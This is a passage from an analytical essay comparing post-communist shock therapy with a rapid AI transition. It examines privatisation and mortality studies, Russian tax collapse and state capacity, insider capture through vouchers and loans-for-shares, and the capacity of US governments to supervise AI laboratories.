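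Argentina is a recent example of shock therapy. President Javier Milei took office in December 2023, roughly halved the dollar value of the peso and cut public spending enough to balance the budget in 2024. According to official figures, prices rose by 211 percent in 2023, 118 percent in 2024 and about 31 percent in 2025. The economy shrank by between 1 and 2 percent in 2024 and grew again in 2025. The poverty rate rose from about 42 percent in the second half of 2023 to 53 percent in the first half of 2024, then fell to about 32 percent a year later.

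Like Bolivia in 1985, Argentina already had private firms, banks and commercial courts. Its experience is therefore evidence about ending inflation quickly, on which the two sides largely agree, and not about changing an economic system.

### Did rapid privatisation cost lives?

Deaths matter more to the AI argument than lost output, because a recovery cannot reverse them. In Russia, male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence killed many men of working age. Life expectancy in Poland and the Czech Republic was soon rising.

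David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed mass privatisation, one kind of fast reform, for part of the increase in deaths. Their 2009 paper in *The Lancet*, *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it privatised at least 25 percent of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers. They controlled for price and trade reform, changes in income, initial conditions and other possible causes.

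Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in the death rate of working-age men, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 18 percent. Measuring privatisation by the EBRD's scores instead gave a rise of 7.8 percent. If 10 of every 1,000 such men would otherwise die each year, the larger estimate means about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000. The researchers thought unemployment was one of the links between privatisation and deaths, since state firms had often provided clinics and housing as well as wages.

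The study found no significant increase in deaths, however, in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a church, union, club or other social organisation. This could explain why the Czech Republic used vouchers on a large scale without a rise in mortality. But countries with many such organisations were also mostly richer, further west and better governed, and those differences could explain the result instead.

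The study's result concerns how quickly firms changed owners, after allowing for how quickly governments freed prices. The study did not find that shock therapy as a whole killed people. Poland, the best-known case of shock therapy, did not privatise fast enough to count as a mass privatiser.

Two re-analyses followed in *The Lancet* in 2010. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the link between mass privatisation and higher mortality disappeared with any of three modest changes to the method: recalculating which countries were mass privatisers and when, assuming that privatisation takes a short time to affect health, or allowing each country's death rate to follow its own trend. They also found no sign that Russian regions that privatised more had higher mortality in the early 1990s, and little support for unemployment as the cause. Christopher Gerry, Tomasz Mickiewicz and Zlatko Nikoloski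 re-examined the country data separately and also concluded that the link was not robust.

These criticisms cast serious doubt on the 12.8 percent figure, but they don't show that the true effect is zero. If privatisation starts a steady rise in deaths, controlling for each country's own trend will hide part of the harm. Regional figures can also miss the harm, because each region mixes towns whose main employer was privatised with towns where little happened. The objection about timing is harder to dismiss, since a person who loses a job in December is unlikely to die of the consequences in the same year.

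Alcohol is a rival explanation for the Russian deaths. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking sharply reduced mortality from 1985. When the campaign ended, drinking rose again, and some men whose deaths it had postponed died a few years later, just as the economy collapsed. Because this happened throughout Russia, researchers comparing national death rates could wrongly attribute these deaths to privatisation.

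A later study avoided that problem by comparing towns within Russia. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues, including Stuckler, King, McKee and Popov, published *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia* in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017. They chose 30 towns that each depended on one main industry. Some of the towns had privatised quickly and others slowly. Interviewers collected life histories for about 38,000 people by asking nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners.

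After allowing for age, smoking, drinking, education and hardship, the study found that working-age men in the fast towns had a 13 percent higher death rate than those in the slow ones, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 percent. All the towns had lived through the same price reform, inflation and end of the alcohol campaign, so none of these can easily explain the difference.

The study has its own weaknesses. The interviews took place about twenty years after the events, and people may misremember when a relative died or how much he drank. Families that had moved away or died out could not take part. Towns were not randomly assigned to fast or slow privatisation, and factories already in trouble may have been privatised sooner. Several of the researchers had also written the disputed 2009 paper, so the study did not independently confirm it.

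Even so, the town study is better evidence than the country comparisons because the people it compared had so much else in common. It points to a moderate increase in deaths where a town's main employer was privatised quickly, though the lower limit of the estimate is close to zero. An effect of that size could explain only part of the Russian crisis, in which the age-adjusted death rate for the whole population rose by about a third between 1990 and 1994. No comparable study shows that freeing prices quickly raised death rates, and Poland's experience suggests that it need not.

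## State capacity and the breakdown of institutions

Premise 2 of the argument for speed is that going faster does not add more danger per step than it avoids by shortening the transition. Whether this is true may depend on the government as well as the reform. After freeing prices and giving up its factories, a government has to collect taxes from firms it no longer controls, enforce contracts between strangers, and stop new owners from stripping the assets of firms they have just acquired. This takes state capacity, the ability to tax, enforce law, gather information and carry out decisions. A pace that is safe for a capable government could be ruinous for a weak one, and reform may also use up capacity while it is under way.

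### How the Russian state lost its income

Communist governments took a large share of the economy in tax without needing much skill. Easter (2002), in *Politics of Revenue Extraction in Post-Communist States*, explains that tax officials watched a small number of large state firms whose finances they could see, and often settled the bill by bargaining with managers. In Poland, about 7,800 state enterprises supplied more than 80 percent of tax revenue. In Russia, taxes on turnover and profits regularly brought in more than two-thirds of the state's recorded income. Neither country's tax office had learned to find millions of traders and employees who might be unwilling to pay.

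Rapid reform reduced tax revenue in several ways. When prices jump, a tax bill loses real value between when officials calculate it and when the firm pays. If prices triple before the firm pays, the payment is worth a third of what the government expected. In Poland this effect may have reduced real revenue by as much as 25 percent in the first year. State firms that lost their subsidies produced less and so owed less tax. New private firms were harder to trace, and governments often gave them tax concessions to help them grow.

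Russia's total government revenue fell from nearly 30 percent of output in 1992 to 25 percent in 1993, and the central government's revenue fell from 17 to 11 percent of output. Output also shrank by about 9 percent in 1993, so the central government lost around 40 percent of its real revenue in one year.

Many firms then stopped paying one another in money. Suppose the army owes a power station 100 million roubles for electricity, and the power station owes the treasury 100 million in tax. If they cancel the two debts, the power station has paid its tax on paper, but the treasury has received no cash, so it cannot pay soldiers or teachers. They then buy less from firms that were already behind on their taxes. By 1998 roughly half of Russian industrial sales involved barter or some other substitute for money, and more than half of employees were waiting for overdue wages.

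Barter also helped the regions keep money from Moscow, because if a firm settles its taxes by resurfacing a local road, the region has no money to pass on. Eckardt (2002), in *Russia's market distorting federalism*, found that many regional governments colluded with large firms to avoid handing over the federal share of taxes.

Evasion becomes safer as it spreads. If a tax office can pursue ten firms a year and twenty are evading, each has a one in two chance of being pursued. If two hundred are evading, the chance falls to one in twenty, even though the office can still pursue ten firms. *Lessons from the Russian Meltdown* (2002), published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, calls the behaviour of Russian firms "rational collective non-compliance".

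The central government responded by bargaining over taxes. Viktor Chernomyrdin, who replaced Gaidar as prime minister, promised "less shock and more therapy". In 1994 his government let Tatarstan, which had threatened to declare independence, keep an extra 25 percent of its value added tax. Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, negotiated a cut of nearly 30 percent in what it owed. Eventually more than half of Russia's 89 regions had their own deals. Large companies won exemptions and deferrals that by 1997 cost the treasury almost $30 billion a year, according to Easter. The government had no unified network of bank accounts, so it relied on thirteen private banks to handle parts of its budget.

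In early 1998, with commodity prices falling, a new Russian government turned to force to collect taxes. The head of the tax service threatened arrests and seizures and promised to be "like a tank". The state still defaulted on its debts in August. RANE's *Russia's 1998 Financial Crisis in the Regions* (2014) describes how regions then defied the federal government. Kemerovo, Tatarstan and Altai banned food exports to other regions, although federal law forbade such bans. Krasnoyarsk and some 30 other regions capped price rises at 10 percent against federal orders. Some regions, including Kaliningrad and Khakassia, refused to send taxes to Moscow.

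Businesses that could not rely on the courts or the police paid for a *krysha*, or "roof", which might be a criminal gang, a private security firm or a group of serving officers. The roof collected debts and kept rival gangs away. Popov's memo for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia lists three monopolies that define a state: using legitimate violence, collecting taxes and issuing money. Russia's government had lost firm control of all three by the late 1990s.

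### What Poland kept

Poland had a similar tax office and ran into similar trouble. Tax revenue fell from 28 percent of output in 1990 to 23 percent in 1991. To hold down wages, and increasingly to raise money, the government relied on the *popiwek*, a tax on state firms that gave large pay rises, with penalty rates of up to 500 percent. Many firms didn't pay it. Railway workers went on hunger strike against the tax, and 66 of Poland's 70 coal mines stopped work in November 1990 over wage policy.

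The Polish government gradually replaced the popiwek, a tax it could not enforce, with a personal income tax that people would accept. The new tax took effect in 1992, with a rise in wages to lessen its impact on workers. In 1994 the government abandoned the popiwek and set up a permanent commission in which ministers, employers and unions negotiated pay. Income tax grew from 2 percent of tax revenue in 1991 to 25 percent in 1993. Poles filed 10 million returns in the first year and 16 million in 1996. Russia, with nearly four times as many people, did not receive 10 million until 2000.

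Easter attributes the difference mainly to politics, and very little to the skill of either country's tax officials. Polish workers had a long record of organised protest, so the government had to bargain with them openly, which gave it a broad and reliable source of income. Russia's government bargained privately with governors and company directors, who kept withholding money whenever it suited them.

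Poland also had an intact state, with the same borders, currency and ministries as before. Its judges could apply a 1934 commercial code that the communists had never fully repealed, and citizens had been able to challenge official decisions in an administrative court since 1980. Poland freed its prices in a day, but even with these institutions it needed two years to introduce an income tax, more than three to introduce value added tax, and more than four to settle how it would negotiate wages.

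### What had broken before reform began

Much of the damage to Russia's institutions came before January 1992. The Communist Party had held the regions together, and by the end of 1991 Yeltsin had banned it. Soviet officials were switching their loyalty to the new Russian government, which offered them a chance to keep their offices, assets and powers. Managers had been moving assets out of state firms since the late 1980s. In late 1991 Yeltsin exempted Russia's regions from passing their taxes to the Soviet budget, to deprive Gorbachev's government of money. The regions learned this method from Yeltsin and later withheld taxes from his own government.

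Reform reduced state revenue further, through inflation that eroded tax payments and the sudden loss of profits from state firms. Chernomyrdin's government lost more revenue later through the exemptions and regional treaties it granted after slowing reform. Åslund and other defenders of shock therapy cite this period to argue that Russia failed because its reforms were too timid. The timing gives their argument some support, since the government made its costliest bargains in the slower years. But by then the rapid privatisation of 1993 and 1994 had put much of industry in private or half-private hands, and the government depended on a few large companies. In the mid-1990s, the twenty most profitable supplied more than two-thirds of the central government's income.

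One country's history cannot show how much weaker its state would have been under a slower programme. Comparing the former Soviet republics is a better test. They all went through the Soviet collapse, so the collapse alone cannot explain why some of their governments lost more capacity than others.

### Did mass privatisation weaken governments?

Hamm, King and Stuckler made this comparison in *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (2012). King and Stuckler had also written the disputed 2009 paper on mortality. The three theorize that state firms' profits had financed the budget, so a government that gives the firms away for vouchers loses those profits and receives almost nothing in return. In their account, the new owners are thousands of citizens with a few shares each, too scattered to control the managers, who strip assets, trade by barter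 and stop paying tax. The government can then no longer pay its officials properly, corruption spreads, and the courts and regulators that private firms need do not develop.

Reformers had predicted the opposite. They expected the government to save money on subsidies and to collect more tax as firms became more productive.

The main statistical tests cover 24 or 25 countries from 1990 to 2000. The threshold for mass privatisation is 25 percent of large enterprises, as in the mortality paper. Hamm and colleagues measured capacity by real government spending per person, because spending as a share of output can look stable when spending and output collapse together. They controlled for price liberalisation, democracy, oil, war, education, urbanisation and initial income.

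In mass-privatising countries, government spending was lower by about 20 percent of its 1992 level, and output per person by about 16 percent of its 1990 level. Freeing prices was also associated with lower spending and output. Managers in the mass-privatising countries rated their governments worse on efficiency and on protecting property, and reported paying more in bribes.

When Hamm and colleagues divided the sample, they found the fall in spending only in the former Soviet republics, where it was about 23 percent, and no significant effect elsewhere. Only two of the 11 mass privatisers on their list, the Czech Republic and Romania, were outside the former Soviet Union. The result could mean that governments with sounder institutions can privatise quickly without harm, but two countries are too few to establish that.

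The study also used a survey of several thousand firms. The table shows odds ratios for privatised firms relative to the comparison firms. A ratio of 1.78 means the odds were 78 percent higher, and a ratio below 1 means they were lower.

| Outcome | Countries with mass privatisation | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trades by barter | 1.78 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Has overdue taxes | 1.56 | 1.39 |
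| Raised investment | 0.59 | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Raised sales | 0.64 | 0.82 (not significant) |
| Hired more workers | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Barter was much more common only where privatisation had been rapid and broad, which fits the theory well. Overdue taxes fit it less well, because privatised firms were behind on them in both groups of countries. Hamm and colleagues say they compare privatised firms with state-owned ones, but the variable as they list it separates privatised firms from all others, most of which were new private businesses. New businesses tend to grow faster than old factories, whoever owns the factories, which may explain part of the gap in investment, sales and hiring.

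A weak government might choose mass privatisation because it can manage nothing better, and its weakness, rather than the policy, might then cause the economic decline. Hamm and colleagues tested for this and found no sign that weak states were more likely to adopt the policy. They could not settle whether lower state capacity caused the slump or the slump lowered capacity, since a government collects less tax and spends less when its economy shrinks. When they held government spending constant, the effect of mass privatisation on output disappeared in the former Soviet republics. They read this as evidence that mass privatisation reduced output by weakening the state, but the effect could also disappear if falling output had reduced spending.

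By contrast, *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) found, using data on 23 countries from 1990 to 2003, that mass privatisation raised growth, while other methods had no significant effect. Its explanation is that vouchers quickly cut the ties between governments and firms. Both findings could be true, because Hamm and colleagues measured how far output stood below its 1990 level, and a country whose output has fallen a long way can grow quickly as it recovers. But the findings point to opposite policies, and the data cover too few countries for either to rule out the other.

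### The same reform under large and small bureaucracies

Comparing regions inside one country avoids many of these difficulties. Russia privatised most of its manufacturing within two years under a single national programme, but the number of officials per person varied widely between regions. In *Helping Hand or Grabbing Hand*, Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2009) asked whether privatisation worked better in regions with more officials per person. Earle and Gehlbach were also among the critics of the 2009 mortality paper.

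The follow-up study in *Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Gehlbach, 2012) covers 26,521 current and former state-owned manufacturing firms from 1985 to 2004. It measures how much each firm produced from its workers and equipment, and compares privatised firms with state firms in the same industry and year. It also accounts for each firm's earlier trend, so that improvements already under way are not attributed to privatisation.

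On average, privatisation to Russian owners lowered productivity by about 3 to 5 percent, whereas comparable studies found gains in Hungary and Romania. The effect varied more across Russian regions than across countries, from an estimated loss of 54 percent in North Ossetia to a gain of 38 percent in Kamchatka, although these extremes come from regions with few firms and are imprecise.

Privatisation worked better in regions that had more officials per person. Where regions had twice as many, the study estimated that the effect was about 12 percentage points more favourable, enough to turn a 5 percent loss into a 7 percent gain. Income per person, education, climate and natural resources did not reliably predict the result. The relevant officials handled licences, permits and inspections. The size of other parts of the bureaucracy, which had little direct control over local business, made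 no difference. This strengthens the case that administration mattered, rather than some general advantage of well-staffed regions.

Earle (2011) reports in *Bigger Bureaucracy Can Be Better* that firms in Russian regions with more officials spent less time and money obtaining licences and paid smaller kickbacks, even though Russian officials were notorious for demanding bribes. This may be because queues were shorter, or because applicants could go to a second official if the first asked for too much. The regional differences in the number of officials seem to go back to Soviet development plans, so they are unlikely to be a result of successful privatisation. Russia's bureaucracy was small overall. Public administration employed 2.5 percent of the country's workers in 2009, compared with an average of 9 percent in rich countries in the early 1990s.

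The estimated effect of privatisation on firms' productivity was about zero in 1994 and 1995, fell to a loss of roughly 15 percent from 1996 to 1998, and returned to zero over the next few years. By 2005 privatised firms were about 30 percent more productive than they would have been without privatisation. Brown and colleagues caution that the 2005 data differ from the rest, but the recovery was already visible in 2003.

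Both research teams conclude that rapid privatisation did badly in Russia at first and that the condition of the administration was a large part of the reason. Hamm and colleagues argue that mass privatisation destroyed state capacity, while Brown and colleagues argue that the capacity a region had inherited determined how well privatisation turned out. Both can be right, in which case a weak government would get worse results from fast reform and become weaker still. Their estimates of the harm are harder to reconcile. A 5 percent productivity loss in manufacturing is far too small to account for a 16 percent loss of output across the economy, so either most of the damage came through the government's finances or the cross-country estimate is too high.

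The regional study provides better evidence for premise 2, because it compares regions that went through the same reform at the same time and differed only in their administration. It supports the idea that the harm from a fast reform depends on the state that undergoes it. It does not show that slower privatisation would have gone better in the badly staffed regions, since no region tried it.

In the earlier example of the hazard formula with k = 2, the safest speed was 2, but it falls to 1 if weak capacity raises the step risk c from 0.0025 to 0.01. At speed 2, a weak government faces a total hazard of 0.25, while a capable one faces 0.10. Slowing to speed 1 lowers the weak government's total only to 0.20, so it would gain much more from building capacity than from slowing down.

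Weak capacity may also make waiting more dangerous. Dual-track pricing, for example, breaks down if officials cannot enforce deliveries. If weakness raised the state risk s from 0.01 to 0.04 and also raised c to 0.01, the safest speed would again be 2. A weak state is therefore a reason for gradual reform only if it can manage the intermediate stages better than rapid reform.

### How AI could overload a government

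A fast AI transition could send government agencies more work than they can handle, even though it would not start with the collapse of a country. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond sketches what might happen in the United States if AI advanced quickly and government hardly changed. By the early 2030s in this scenario, AI tax accountants make everyone's tax affairs more complicated, and the tax office audits a far smaller share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts. New drugs pile up at the regulator, and some states let patients bypass it. Agencies suffer the equivalent of a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by sending it more requests than it can answer.

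Russian tax inspectors could also pursue only a limited number of firms, so each additional evader made the others less likely to be caught. AI could cause a similar overload even if nobody means to defy the state, because it lets people produce applications, appeals and lawsuits with very little time or money, while officials still have to decide each one.

Hammond expects private bodies to take over work that government can no longer do. Businesses would settle disputes before AI arbitrators, insurers and online platforms would check the safety of products, and neighbourhoods would buy their own surveillance. He gives ride-hailing as a small example. He writes that taxis in New York went from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing companies. Many passengers preferred the new service, so private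 replacement need not look like a Russian protection racket. But with both the racket and the gated neighbourhood, people who cannot pay get less protection than they had before.

The scenario, which Hammond presents as informed speculation, depends on the assumption that government barely adapts. He draws advice from it in his later essay *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), where he argues that agencies would need deep changes to hiring, procurement and administrative procedure, and that extra layers of approval for their own use of AI would make failure more likely.

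Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could make a state too powerful as well as too weak. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" in which state and society keep each other in check. AI could push a country out of this corridor towards an "absent Leviathan", if companies and private groups become too powerful for the government to control, or towards a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone. Post-communist reformers had far less reason to fear that the state would gain too much capacity. In an AI transition, a government that builds capacity in a hurry may also remove the checks that make that capacity safe.

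### DOGE and shock therapy

In January 2025 President Trump set up DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, to cut federal spending and staff quickly. In *Shock therapy comes home to roost*, the historian Nils Gilman compares DOGE with Eastern Europe's reforms. He argues that in both cases a new elite believed gradual change would give defenders of the old system time to resist, wanted cuts so deep that its opponents could never reverse them, and accepted that this would cause great suffering.

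The comparison is fair about how the two groups thought about speed. Balcerowicz also wanted to act before opponents recovered, and advocates of the big bang wanted to make their reforms irreversible. The comparison fits the content of the reforms less well. Poland's government was building a new tax system while it freed prices, whereas the US Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Polish public spending also rose from 47 to 50 percent of output between 1989 and 1995, according to Easter, which fits poorly with Gilman's description of shock therapy as a rapid disassembly of the state, including its welfare services.

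Freeing prices also reduced the state's work, since officials no longer had to set the price of bread once shops could. DOGE, by contrast, mostly cut staff and left in force the laws they had to administer. Earle warned against this when President Dmitry Medvedev planned to cut Russia's bureaucracy by 20 percent. If a government cuts staff without cutting red tape, people wait longer for permits and are more tempted to pay bribes to skip the queue.

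Gilman himself lists important differences. Communist economies had stagnated for decades, while the American economy was the strongest in the world, so American voters had less reason to put up with hardship. The United States also had a professional civil service, a long tradition of the rule of law and strong private associations, all of which help people resist. Evidence from Russia's regions suggests they would also limit the harm from a rapid change. They don't protect an agency that has already lost its staff, however, and replacing a specialist who left in a week may take several years of training.

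### What American governments can do now

The US government showed in 2026 that it could act quickly against an AI company. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

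A government can stop a release with legal power and a decision, but to run a licensing system it also needs published standards, staff who can test the models, and procedures that treat similar companies alike. Political scientists call the power to command "despotic" and the ability to carry out policy throughout society "infrastructural". The Russian tax chief who promised to be like a tank had some despotic power but very little infrastructural power. The US government is far stronger than Russia's was in 1998, but the events of June are evidence of its power to command, and provide little evidence about whether it could supervise a dozen fast-moving laboratories month after month.

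Several states are building more regular supervision. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

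Until those audits begin, officials will get most of their information from the companies' own reports. Russia's treasury had a similar problem when it relied on regional governors to report what they had collected. This matters even if a company is honest. Anthropic noticed an acceleration only afterwards, so it could not have reported it within 72 hours.

### Whether AI could supply the missing capacity

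AI might help governments keep up with AI. It can read tax returns, check applications and search safety reports for inconsistencies at any hour. The Russian regional study found that privatisation went better in regions with more officials, and how much AI would help may depend on the reason. If more officials meant shorter queues, software that let each official handle twice as many permits might bring a similar benefit. Faster software would do little if the advantage was that applicants could turn to a second official when the first demanded a bribe, since one person would still control the decision.

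Bullock and colleagues report a case that shows how the benefit can be lost. A government introduced an AI system to detect fraudulent firms. The system flagged firms correctly, and inspectors who visited confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department had no clear process for following up the results, so it acted on them slowly and inconsistently. A better model would have found more fake firms without fixing that problem.

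Buying the capacity from private companies would be quicker than building it. In Hammond's scenario, the federal government eventually buys so much that it does little more than manage contracts. Russia also solved an urgent problem by having private banks handle its budget, but this left the government dependent on them for a basic function. An agency that used a laboratory's model to supervise that laboratory would be similarly dependent on it, and would also need a way to know that the model was reliable.

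Building institutions also takes time. Even with a cooperative public and working courts, Poland took more than four years to put its new tax and wage arrangements in place. If AI laboratories improve their models at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, four years would bring as much progress as eight used to. AI could speed up drafting and paperwork, but strikes, elections and negotiations with unions took up much of Poland's four years, and people would still have to agree to the results.

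William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for this reason that some work has to be done in advance. They think AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years and force governments to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Advanced AI may help with many of these decisions, but some will arise before it is available or trustworthy enough. For example, rules about who may control the most powerful systems are of little use after someone has taken control of them. In Poland in 1990, citizens could challenge official decisions in a court that had been hearing such cases for ten years, so reformers did not have to design one during the big bang.

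## Capture by insiders when change is fast

Russia gave away or sold most of its industry before its courts could protect shareholders. The results test premise 3 of the argument for speed, that conditions after the transition are safer and stay that way. Even if a country gets through a dangerous transition quickly, a few people who were well placed at the start may own most of the result.

### How managers and workers gained control of Russian firms

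When Anatoly Chubais took charge of privatisation in October 1991, the Russian government had no programme for it and cared more about prices and the budget. *Privatizing Russia*, by the economists Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), describes the programme that followed, whose design drew on their own ideas.

The government let local authorities sell most small shops. It turned larger firms into joint-stock companies and at first held all the shares. Each company's workers and managers then chose one of three options.

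| Option | What insiders received | Firms choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers got 25 percent free, without votes. Managers could buy 5 percent at a nominal price, and both could buy another 10 percent at a discount. | 21.0% |
| 2 | Workers and managers together could buy 51 percent, with votes, and another 5 percent cheaply. | 77.8% |
| 3 | Managers could buy up to 40 percent very cheaply if they promised to avoid bankruptcy. | 1.3% |

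Most firms chose the second option, usually because insiders feared that outsiders would otherwise take control. It was also cheap, because the rules set the price at 1.7 times the value in the company's July 1992 accounts, and inflation soon made that price trivial. If prices rose tenfold before the workers paid, a share priced at 1,700 roubles cost them the equivalent of 170 at the earlier prices. They could even pay with the firm's retained profits.

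From October 1992 to January 1993, any Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for about five US cents, and almost everyone did. Holders could bid their vouchers for shares at an auction, hand them to an investment fund or sell them. But the auctions usually took place after insiders had bought their shares, and the average company offered voucher holders only about 22 percent of its stock.

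Those shares sold for very little. An average company in the auctions had about 1,300 employees and share capital with a book value of 50 million roubles. From April to June 1993, bidders paid $3 to $5 for each 1,000 roubles of capital, which valued the whole company at between $150,000 and $250,000. Vouchers were trading at around $10 in 1993, so all 150 million were worth about $1.5 billion. Political risk and the poor state of the factories partly explain the low prices, but buyers also had reason to wonder how much of any profit would reach a small outside shareholder.

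In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 Russian voucher funds, which held shares in about 5,000 privatised enterprises. Insiders dominated these enterprises, so the funds had relatively little effect on their management, even though pooling thousands of vouchers should have given each fund more influence than its members had separately.

Among the insiders, managers had the advantage over workers. They bought shares from their employees and at the auctions. The state also offered blocks of shares to investors who promised to put money into the company, and Boycko and colleagues acknowledged that this had often meant giving the shares to managers, their relatives and their friends. By October 1993, less than a year after the first auctions, nearly 6,000 firms with about a third of the industrial workforce had gone through the process.

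### How a controlling owner takes value from the others

Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had once supported rapid mass privatisation. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they tried to explain why the revival they had hoped for never came. They concluded that rapid mass privatisation is likely to produce massive self-dealing unless a country already has good institutions for controlling self-dealing. Self-dealing means that the people who control a company make it do business with them on terms that harm its other owners.

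One form of capture is dilution. Suppose a company is worth 100 and has 100 shares, of which insiders hold 60 and outsiders 40. The insiders vote to issue 100 new shares and sell them to themselves for 0.10 each. The company is now worth 110, including the 10 they paid, and each of its 200 shares is worth 0.55. The outsiders' shares have fallen in value from 40 to 22, and the insiders have gained 18.

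Transfer pricing lets a controlling owner move profit out of a company before other shareholders can claim it. Suppose one owner holds 51 percent of an oil company that spends 50 to pump oil worth 100. If the company sells the oil for 60 to a trading firm that the same owner fully owns, it reports a profit of 10 instead of 50. The other shareholders' part of the profit falls from 24.5 to 4.9. The owner gets 45.1, with 5.1 from the oil company and 40 from the trading firm, instead of the 25.5 from a sale at full price.

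Where company law works, outside shareholders can challenge both deals in court, but in Russia they usually could not win. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) reports that the businessmen Mikhail Khodorkovsky and Vladimir Potanin, who later championed open corporate accounts, were still expropriating outside investors in 1999.

Both the speed and the design of the programme contributed to the problem. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, blamed the allocation of shares to insiders and company boundaries that made no sense in a market. A slower programme with the same allocation might have given the same people control a few years later. The extra time would have helped outsiders only if Russia had used it to build courts and a securities regulator that could stop self-dealing.

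### Loans for shares

Voucher privatisation ended in mid-1994, when the state still held large stakes in oil and metals companies. In 1995 Potanin, then a banker, proposed that businessmen lend the government money and manage some of these stakes as security. If the government did not repay the loans by September 1996, the lenders could sell the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million and repaid nothing, and the lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves.

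*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) re-examined the auctions fifteen years later. Managers got most of the 43 companies on the original list removed, and investors eventually bid for stakes in 12. The winner was often a front for the firm running the auction and bid just above the starting price. Organisers disqualified rivals on what looked like technicalities. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winning one. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in its Siberian home town on a day when the local airport was closed, and the company's own pension fund won.

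The table compares what the state received for five of the stakes with their stock market value in October 1995.

| Company | Winner | Stake | State received, $ million | Market value, $ million | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky | 45% | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45% |
| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13% |
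| Surgutneftegaz | Its managers | 40% | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69% |
| LUKoil | Its managers | 5% | 41.0 | 383.0 | 89% |

On these figures, the three outside businessmen saved about $185 million, while the managers of the two other oil companies saved $542 million. Treisman concludes that the biggest winners were the "red directors", Soviet-era managers who used the scheme to tighten their hold on firms they already ran. But the figure for Surgutneftegaz is too high, because the winner also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes.

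Treisman also notes that governments in other emerging markets sold shares at an average discount of about 34 percent, so most of the outsiders' discounts were not unusual. The outsiders also took large risks. Investors expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win the presidential election in June 1996 and cancel the deals. The companies had enormous debts, and criminal gangs were selling the output of some of them. In 1997 the state had to postpone or cancel several auctions of similar oil stakes because nobody bid.

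But the market price understates what control was worth. Suppose a company is worth 100 if run honestly, and whoever holds 51 percent can divert half of what belongs to the other shareholders. Small investors know this, so they pay only 0.50 for each percent of the company, and a 51 percent stake costs 25.5. To a buyer who will divert, that stake is worth 51 plus half of the remaining 49, or 75.5, so even at the full market price the buyer gets control for about a third of its value. Potanin's stake in Norilsk Nickel was only 38 percent of the shares but carried 51 percent of the votes.

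The government had several reasons to accept the scheme. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation in 1995 but had raised only about $36 million by September, and parliament had banned the sale of oil stakes. Chubais wanted to replace managers who were stripping assets from their firms. The scheme also gave the lenders a strong interest in Yeltsin's victory, because the loans came before the election and the sale of the shares came after it.

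None of this explains why the government let the lenders keep the shares after Yeltsin won. It could have borrowed the money elsewhere, repaid the lenders and sold the stakes for more. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin had such serious heart trouble that officials were too busy keeping him alive to start another fight.

### The reformers' defence

Chubais later said that the purpose of privatising so fast was to destroy communism, and that each firm taken from the state made communism's return less likely. Boycko and colleagues argued more generally that freeing prices and cutting subsidies hurt people at first, but privatisation gives them something. A fast programme, they argued, gives enough people enough that they will defend the reforms. They also thought privatisation was so slow by nature that any further delay would stop it.

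They also denied that the programme had handed power to insiders, arguing that insiders already had it. Managers had run their firms with little supervision since the late 1980s, and the managers' and workers' lobbies controlled parliament. A programme that forced large outside shareholders on them would never have passed. The reformers split that opposition by offering workers generous terms.

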